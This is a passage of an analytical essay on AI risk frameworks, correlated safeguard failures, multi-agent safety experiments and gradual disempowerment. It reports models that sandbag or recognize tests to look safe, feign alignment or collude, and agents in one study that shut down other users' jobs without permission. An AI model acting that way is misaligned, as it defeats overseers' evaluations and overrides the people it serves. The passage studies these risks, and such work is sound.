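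OpenAI probably could not have done this without treating hacking separately. Someone who can judge whether a model's advice would help grow a virus usually can't judge whether it has found a serious flaw in a web browser. The remedies also differ, since a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions won't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code. In the 1950s, Hitch made much the same point about narrow problems. A company that waited for a single test for all dangers would probably never test anything.

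But even after the problem is divided, it is still hard to choose a criterion within each part. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to cover any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now the company assesses only AI research, partly because that is easier to measure. It would count the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons likely related to automation.

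Even a threshold of doubling the speed of progress has been hard to define. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure of computing and efficiency, doubling the speed means they become 81 times better, which is two years' progress in one. But if AI tools double the speed of research while a shortage of chips halves it, the overall speed stays the same. Anthropic decided in July that it would not count this as crossing the threshold, since the two effects might continue to cancel. This is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. It would be a poor measure of how much the company already depends on AI to do its research, because that dependence could be very high without any change in the measured speed.

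### What separate limits add up to

The frameworks mostly describe acceptable risk in words, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a developer allows a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe in each of five independent domains, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 percent. If ten independent developers do the same, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent.

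| Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe | One domain | Five domains |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 1% | 4.9% |
| Ten developers | 9.6% | 39% |

Every developer in the bottom row has stayed within the limit it promised for every domain. To hold the total risk to 1 percent, each developer would have to limit the risk in each domain to about 0.02 percent, or one chance in 5,000.

The 39 percent figure assumes that the fifty risks are independent. The total would be 1 percent if the same event would cause all fifty catastrophes, and 50 percent if no two could happen in the same year. Some developers may also stay far below the limit. The example shows that a limit which sounds strict for one domain at one company can allow a great deal of risk overall, but it doesn't show that the real risk is near 39 percent.

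### Dangers that cross domains

A model can also pass a separate test in each domain but fail one that considers the domains together. Suppose a group that wants to release a dangerous pathogen must both produce it and break into a company's computers to get past a safety check. Without AI, it has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each, so its chance of doing both is 1 percent. A model that raises only one of these chances to 30 percent raises the chance of doing both to 3 percent, while a model that raises each to 30 percent raises it to 9 percent. If the developer's biology and hacking teams each accept anything below a fivefold increase, both will approve a model that makes the attack nine times as likely.

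Some causes affect all the domains. Anthropic writes that automated AI research could make every other danger on its list develop very quickly. Deception is another, since a model that underperforms on purpose could appear safe in both biology and hacking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

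A shared cause can make two or more catastrophes in the same year much more likely than if the risks were independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a developer's models can fool the tests. If they can, the yearly risk in each of the five domains is 9.1 percent, and if they can't, it is 0.1 percent, so each domain still averages 1 percent. The developer's chance of at least one catastrophe in a year falls slightly, from 4.9 to 4.2 percent, but its chance of two or more rises about sevenfold, from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, and governments would find two at once much harder to cope with.

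Setting limits one domain at a time also makes it easy to undervalue work on the shared cause. If better tests halve the chance that models can fool them, the risk in each domain falls by 0.45 points and the risk across all five by about 1.9. A biology team that pays for the tests from its own budget and counts only biological risk will see about a quarter of the benefit. The delivery manager's accounts missed the same kind of spillover, but here counting it would strengthen the case for the project.

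A company can deal with some of this by adding tests that combine domains, or by making one team responsible for finding out whether models cheat on tests. It can do either while keeping the separate domains, but someone needs the authority to fund work that no single domain team would choose to pay for.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Dividing the problem by developer raises a different difficulty, because one company's actions may change what users and rivals do. If a company refuses to help someone make a weapon, that person can try a competitor's model. This is why some clauses in the frameworks concern absolute risk, the danger a model still poses after its developer adds safeguards, while others concern marginal risk, the amount the model adds to the danger rivals' models already pose.

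Anthropic's first policy was based on absolute risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

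The current policy uses both criteria. In its risk reports, Anthropic must analyze the absolute risk that remains from each threat and acknowledge when it is significant, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. But the company may go ahead partly because its own contribution to the risk is small. If it does so when the risk across the industry is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision, as well as executives.

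OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

For a single decision, marginal risk is often the right criterion, because withholding a model does little good if everyone who would misuse it can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But the criterion can fail badly when every developer uses it. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and there is a 4 percent chance each year that someone will use one of them to cause a catastrophe. The chance stays at 4 percent as long as any of the companies offers such a model, and would be zero if none did. Each company can correctly say that its own model adds no risk, so the ten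 marginal risks sum to zero even though the models together create a 4 percent annual risk.

The baseline can also rise over time. If two developers take turns releasing models, and each new model adds half a percentage point to the yearly risk, ten releases add 5 points, though no single release looks very bad. OpenAI's rule limits this increase by requiring the company to stay safer than its rival, but it still lets the most careless company influence everyone else's standards.

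A simple marginal analysis also assumes that a developer's decision won't change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), believes that good safety practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. He also admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the strategy a bad deal, because Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as toward safety practices that he considers badly inadequate. Both effects are hard to estimate, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that they cancel.

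In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic makes no firm promise for when competitors are close behind and some are careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

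### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He said the main reasons were to improve the security of the model weights, the numbers a thief could use to run the model, and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to safety-related projects.

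The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's model the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. He thought the true figure was slightly higher. Anthropic had delayed one training run without stopping its other research, so most of the work that leads to better models could continue.

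These two accounts are compatible because they use different criteria. Amodei's reasons concern how well protected and how well aligned the next model will be, while Lifland's estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be well worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. A much longer postponement might achieve very little if Anthropic improves nothing in the meantime. Judging the delay by Amodei's criterion would require comparing Anthropic's security and alignment in January with what they were in November.

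Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The ground Anthropic may lose is evidence that the company is serious, but it doesn't measure any gain in safety. Anthropic could also lose less than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

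Lifland's criterion still matters because Amodei has also argued for buying time. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. It suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and two or three days is almost nothing by comparison.

Another of Amodei's proposals would gain more time. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop future ones, and Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated the effects of applying the waits to every improvement throughout the period of rapid automation.

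| Wait after each new model | Median delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Median delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait can postpone these abilities longer than a six-week training delay because the wait recurs with every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found broadly similar results for superintelligence, with a 14-day wait delaying it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explained that during the wait researchers would keep using the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse. But they used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence that the forecasting model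 is right.

### Limits on the total

If separate limits can add up to too much risk, an obvious remedy is to set the total first. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) recommends that developers decide how much risk is tolerable and then derive their capability thresholds and safeguards from that. A regulator could similarly set a total for the whole industry and divide it among companies and domains.

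Setting limits for different domains together could be cheaper as well as safer. Suppose a company faces a 2 percent yearly risk in each of two domains, and cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point costs $10 million in biology and $50 million in hacking. Reducing both risks to 1 percent would cost $600 million, but reducing biology to 0.5 percent and hacking to 1.5 percent would give almost the same total risk for $400 million.

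But nobody can measure the risk of an engineered pandemic to within a tenth of a percentage point, or compare it that precisely with the risk of a cyberattack. A company would also have an incentive to underestimate the risk in one domain so it could take more in another. Separate thresholds waste money, but they make such trades harder. A regulator could reasonably keep them as minimum standards and use a rough estimate of total risk to decide whether they are strict enough.

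Anthropic's proposal for the industry relies more on arguments than on numbers. Every leading developer would make a strong case that its models are safe, and outside bodies, ideally governments, would decide which cases are good enough. A company could not excuse itself by pointing to a careless rival, because the rival would face the same rule. But the outside bodies could still approve ten companies one at a time without asking whether ten were too many.

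Other proposals would limit how fast the whole field moves. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that these tools did not yet exist and that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In October, Anthropic stated in a new roadmap that rules against releasing dangerous models might need to be combined with rules on the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

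Lifland favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research over blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He doubts that regulators could decide which models to block without making disputed judgments. Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the size of training runs and ban some research.

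Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. Much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how long it will take to learn to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that learning to make AI safe will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

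A cap on computing power slows progress in every domain at once, so regulators don't have to know how hacking and biology combine, as they would to add up the risks. They can also count chips much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But computing power is only a proximate indicator, in McKean's sense. As researchers find more efficient methods, the same number of chips will produce more capable models, so a cap that is strict enough in its first year could be far too loose a few years later.

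## Testing AI safeguards and agents one at a time

A developer whose model crosses a danger threshold in some domain usually adds several safeguards, because no single one is reliable enough. It might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a filter on what users send, and have people review suspicious conversations. Engineers call this defense in depth, which means arranging several imperfect protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. According to NEI Magazine, the International Atomic Energy Agency's version for nuclear power has five levels, which run from preventing departures from normal operation to limiting the harm from escaped radiation.

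### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of the others, all three fail together in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as an unfamiliar kind of request, defeats all three safeguards in 5 percent of cases. Each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time overall, but all three fail together about 5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as before. Testing each safeguard separately will give a 10 percent failure rate in both situations. Running all three on the same 1,000 cases should produce about one joint failure in the first situation and 50 in the second, provided the shared cause is as common in the tests as in real use.

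The shared cause also affects which safeguard is worth adding next. Suppose the developer can add either Safeguard A, which fails in only 5 percent of cases, or Safeguard B, which fails in half. Safeguard A's failures are exactly the cases in which the shared cause defeats the existing safeguards, while Safeguard B fails for unrelated reasons.

| Safeguards in use | Failure rate of the new one alone | Chance that all fail together |
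|---|---|---|
| The original three | | 5.01% |
| The original three and A | 5% | 5.00% |
| The original three and B | 50% | 2.5% |

Safeguard A looks ten times as good as safeguard B when each is tested separately, but adding A barely reduces the risk, while adding B halves it. Nuclear designers try to avoid choosing safeguards like A by mistake. IAEA rules require equipment for severe accidents to be independent, as far as practicable, of the equipment for more frequent ones.

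Safeguards built separately may not fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs do. In 1984, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and the researchers ran every version on a million test cases. Each version got more than 99 percent of the cases right, and six made no mistakes. But the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, and on some cases eight of them failed at once. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1 percent of cases, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of seeing even one case with eight failures would have been only about one in 5,000. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone tend to make the same mistakes,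 and the students largely agreed about which parts of the problem were hardest.

AI models seem to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. When five programs from different models voted on each answer, reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get more capable, which would make one model a poorer check on another. These results concern bugs in programs, and nobody has measured joint failures of AI safeguards nearly as thoroughly.

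### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

Without such measurements, Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out from the literature which alignment methods would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven methods and seven conditions that might defeat them:

- the method costs so much that developers won't use it;
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps;
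- models start pretending to be aligned early in training;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

They then decided whether each condition was a weakness of each method. The counts below come from their summary table.

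| Method | How it works | Weaknesses | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates them by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers adjust internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
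| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |

The first three methods are the cheapest, and they have almost the same weaknesses. All five weaknesses of human feedback are also weaknesses of the other two, so a developer who uses all three is still exposed to all five. Human feedback and debate each have five weaknesses, so they look equally good when judged separately. But for a developer who already uses representation engineering, adding human feedback leaves two conditions that could defeat both methods, while adding debate leaves only one. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, though they note that nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general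 system.

These ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgments, and they call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Their text doesn't always match their table. For example, the text allows that deception and collusion might also defeat iterated amplification, which would raise its count from two to four. A shared weakness also means only that both methods might fail under some condition. Two methods that share five rare weaknesses could fail together far less often than two that share one common weakness. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail for different reasons than training does. A developer can use their analysis to decide what to test, but it doesn't provide a number to replace the 5 percent above.

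### Why teams of agents can act less safely

Developers often test an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, by itself, but companies then use several together. Shen, Zhu and colleagues had found that agents that were trained well individually can still act badly as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why.

In one of their tasks, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the instructions, treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to try to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. Doing both was impossible, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis and the budget would pay for treating only 14.

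In some runs, one agent wrote the whole program. In others, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent, with the same model used for every role. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set in which half the articles, including most of the popular ones, were misinformation. The table shows how much worse the teams did than the single agents.

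| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer who had tested it only alone, or only in a team on the second task, would have had no warning of what it would do in a team on the first.

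A lower safety score isn't always a worse decision, since a program could get a perfect score by treating everyone, at $4,000 a patient. But the teams' savings are hard to defend here. Treating one more patient costs an extra $3,500, and 28 percent of the patients have sepsis, so even treating patients at random would save a life for about $12,500.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams generally did less of all three. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these behaviors, which could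 therefore account for 84 percent of the gap. On the news task, the behaviors accounted for only 16 percent, and the researchers could not rule out chance. The researchers observed these behaviors but did not control them, so even the sepsis result does not prove that they caused the gap.

A coder who stays within an assigned part is following instructions, as the delivery manager was. An agent that freely rewrote other people's work would be dangerous in a different way.

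The researchers tried having coders review one another's work, adding separate reviewers, and sending everything through the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole program. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety was also unreliable. A safety lead, a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, worked better. The researchers also had the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over the basic team, in points.

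| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and document together did better than a single agent on the sepsis task but closed only about two-thirds of the gap on the news task. The same combination also worked best when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. The researchers studied only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

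### Agents that work for different people

The sepsis agents at least had a common task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that served different users but drew on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings:

- researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs;
- programmers' agents try to get fixes into a software release before a deadline;
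- patients' agents seek urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- friends' agents arrange a group meal or trip, and one friend has a special request.

In each setting, they compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. They chose requests that current models could handle individually, so any gap would come from poor coordination. The first two rows below show the value of the work completed as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

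| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group bookings, the single agent honored the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes and remedies differed between settings. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value made the Claude teams of four and eight outperform the single agent. In the failed group bookings, the agent that placed the order often did so before reading the message with the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran these bookings, putting a lead in charge of checkout hardly helped. Blocking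 checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages made 73 percent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 45 percent for simply running them again.

More communication didn't always help either. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 percent of the time without messages and about 70 percent with them.

A score for the whole group can also leave out whether users consented to what the agents did. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher, because the score counted the value of finished work and not whether the affected users had agreed. The single agent also had the advantage of seeing every user's request, and people with competing interests might not want to share theirs.

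*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) has an even clearer example of what individual tests can miss. Agents in groups of nine chose whether to send their requests to an option called A. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number in their prompts. In the other, each saw a different number, but the full set of prompts across all the groups was the same in both conditions. OpenAI's Sol model chose A almost equally often in the two conditions, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so a tester who recorded only what each agent chose would have seen practically no difference. Yet nine groups finished all eight of their jobs when the agents saw different numbers, and none did when they saw the same number.

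Teams of agents sometimes do better than agents working separately. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 hard mathematics problems to GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35 percent, a team of four solved 57 percent, and a team that worked in planned phases solved 78 percent. The test measured ability rather than safety, but it supports the view that a team's organization matters as well as the model.

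### Safety as a property of the whole system

Knight's co-author, Nancy Leveson, became a prominent critic of judging safety one component at a time. Leveson (2020) describes work on aircraft, medical devices and nuclear power, and on the reports into the Columbia space shuttle and Deepwater Horizon accidents. She told Control, an engineering magazine, that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of how the components interact. She concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that engineers have to control it at that level. *System safety* (2018), a blog post about her work, quotes her warning that improving one subsystem may make the whole system worse. The RAND economists made the same point about suboptimization, and Walsh's calculations on air defense weapons that affect one another are a special case of it.

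The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, shows what she means. The rocket carried two identical navigation units, one as a backup, with software from the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so one number grew too large for the software to store. The specification required a unit to shut down if it detected such an error. The backup shut down first, and the main unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The flight computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

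The same code had flown safely on Ariane 4, and the units did what their specification required, but the specification didn't include the new rocket's flight path. The backup would have helped if one unit had broken, but both units had the same flaw.

Engineers can sometimes design a safeguard to account for how conditions interact. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, a circulating beam is safe when the tunnel is empty, and people can work in the tunnel when the beam is off, so an interlock ties access to the state of the machine. Sakharov (2026) argues in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* that operators must check whether a combination of conditions is safe and whether each step from one combination to another is safe.

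Component tests are still useful. Leveson's accident model includes accidents in which a component fails, and adding more components doesn't help if each one is bad enough. When three programs vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time if each program is wrong 10 percent of the time. But if each is wrong 60 percent of the time, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time, which is worse than using one program.

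A component test could have saved Ariane 5. The official inquiry found that running the navigation unit on the ground with the new rocket's flight path would have exposed the problem. That would have been much cheaper than testing a whole rocket, but someone who understood the whole rocket would have had to supply the right flight path.

Component tests also help people decide who has to fix a problem. If a hospital finds that its sepsis program misses patients, it needs to know whether the program misreads the records or applies a bad treatment rule. Testing the two parts separately is usually the quickest way to find out.

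## AI harms that build up across institutions

People could lose influence because thousands of companies, agencies and households each use AI in sensible ways. A hospital that finds a fault in its sepsis program can order somebody to fix it, but here there may be no faulty program and nobody with authority over the whole. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, called this "gradual disempowerment". They argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and might die out, without any AI system trying to seize power. Carlsmith's chain of steps does not cover this possibility, because it requires AI systems to seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage.

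### Why institutions have needed people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't run without human participation. Companies need workers, who can quit or strike. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Cultures spread through people, so a way of life that left its followers unable to support themselves tended to die out.

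AI could weaken each of these needs. If it does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to those that don't. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for policing and administration has less reason to keep its citizens content. And if AI systems write much of the news and entertainment, ideas can spread without benefiting the people who hold them.

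The pressure can then spread from one institution to another. Companies that profit from AI can lobby for laws that help them automate more. A government that depends on those profits has reason to agree, and it can use AI to influence what its citizens think. Normally one institution can correct another, as when voters make a government break up a monopoly. That is harder here because AI weakens workers, voters and audiences at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues concluded that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this outcome, and that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

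States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and many have been less accountable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government can lose one reason to serve its people and still have others.

### Which parts are suboptimization

A manager who replaces staff with AI counts the wages saved but not the spillover, which is a slight loss of bargaining power for workers everywhere else. If the AI works well, the company has met its own goal and left people as a whole a little worse off. The comparison with RAND's cases is imperfect because the delivery manager worked for an owner who could change his target, while nobody sets targets for humanity.

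The rest of the argument depends on claims about technology and politics.

| Institution | Local goal that AI could meet | What people as a whole could lose | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Cheaper production | The leverage that comes from being needed at work | AI can do nearly all jobs, and ownership and taxes don't make up for lost wages |
| State | Cheaper administration and defense | Rulers' need for citizens' cooperation | Elections and courts are too weak to replace that need |
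| Culture | Content each person prefers | The link between what spreads and what helps people live | People don't notice the harm and change their habits |

If an AI system quietly works against its user, even the local goal goes unmet. This alignment failure would be a problem even if there were only one user and one system.

Competition stops people from simply declining to hand decisions to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, describes how people might increase their share of control relative to other people while reducing humanity's total share. In an invented example, ten companies each produce 1 unit a year and use all of it as people want. A company that hands its decisions to AI produces 1.5 units, but a fifth of that goes to things no person values, leaving 1.2 for what people want.

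| Companies that hand over decisions | Share of all output directed by the people at each of them | Share directed by the people at each other company | Share directed by people in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% | 100% |
| One | 11.4% | 9.5% | 97% |
| Nine | 8.3% | 6.9% | 81% |
| All ten | 8% | | 80% |

The people at each company direct a larger share if they hand over decisions, whatever the other companies do. But when all ten companies do it, each group's share falls from 10 to 8 percent. A government could prevent this with a tax or a rule, much as a firm's head office can charge one department for the trouble it causes another, so the argument also holds only if governments can't or won't act.

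The people in the example get richer, since 12 units now go where they want instead of 10. If the companies went through ten rounds like this, people would be about six times as rich but would direct only about 11 percent of the economy. Judged by income, this would be a success, but someone who cares about influence would worry about how long the owners of that 11 percent could protect their property.

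### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University draws a related distinction between two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by which she means extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She calls a risk decisive if the catastrophe would come from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over, and accumulative if smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She calls her method systems analysis, but it descends from work by Ludwig von Bertalanffy, Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows on how disturbances spread through connected systems, rather than from RAND's comparisons of weapons and budgets.

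Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate how likely it is.

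A list of separate disasters could miss harms that build up together. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10 on some scale. Five AI trends each lower that limit by 1.5, and a cyberattack would be a shock of 4. An analyst who studies only the cyberattack will find it survivable, because 4 is well below 10. Each trend alone lowers the limit only to 8.5, which also looks safe. But all five together lower it to 2.5, so the cyberattack would be fatal. Kasirzadeh calls the wider difficulty the "risk fragmentation problem". Analysts of social harms and analysts of extreme dangers use separate frameworks, so risks can build up without either group noticing.

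A list of AI risks can include slow routes to catastrophe, which is better than leaving them out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has an entry for gradual loss of control, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford their basic needs. But in Kasirzadeh's scenario, surveillance, false content, insecure devices and lost jobs all contribute to the damage, and a list with a separate entry for each may still miss their combined effect.

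Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is mixed evidence, though, because the close connections that spread the virus also helped researchers share its genome and develop vaccines within a year. She is more persuasive about what to monitor. She recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

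Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require a collapse, because people might permanently lose influence while remaining numerous and prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this case separately and sets two conditions for it, that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way ever to regain it. Depending on AI doesn't by itself meet either condition.

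### Ownership, advice and resistance

The fullest reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those owners. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them heavily. Either way, people would still decide what the economy produces, and as customers they would still shape culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that this could concentrate wealth and power in very few hands, and disputes only that everyone would lose power. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power, if alignment is solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The guess came from a couple of days' work, described in the notes as very rough.

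This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers little comfort to people who own no capital. The remedies for them would be much the same, such as wider ownership and political rights that don't depend on having a job.

A second reply is that truthful AI advisers would warn people in time. The leaders of a few powerful countries and companies could ask where their policies were heading, learn that they were about to lose control, and agree to stop. But in the ten-company example, a truthful adviser would tell each company that it does better by handing over decisions, whatever the others do. The advice helps only if it leads to an agreement that all ten will keep. According to the notes, such an agreement should be fairly easy, because there are few important parties and they deal with one another repeatedly. But the notes also include a harder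 case, with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs, in which most people choose AI systems that play down the danger.

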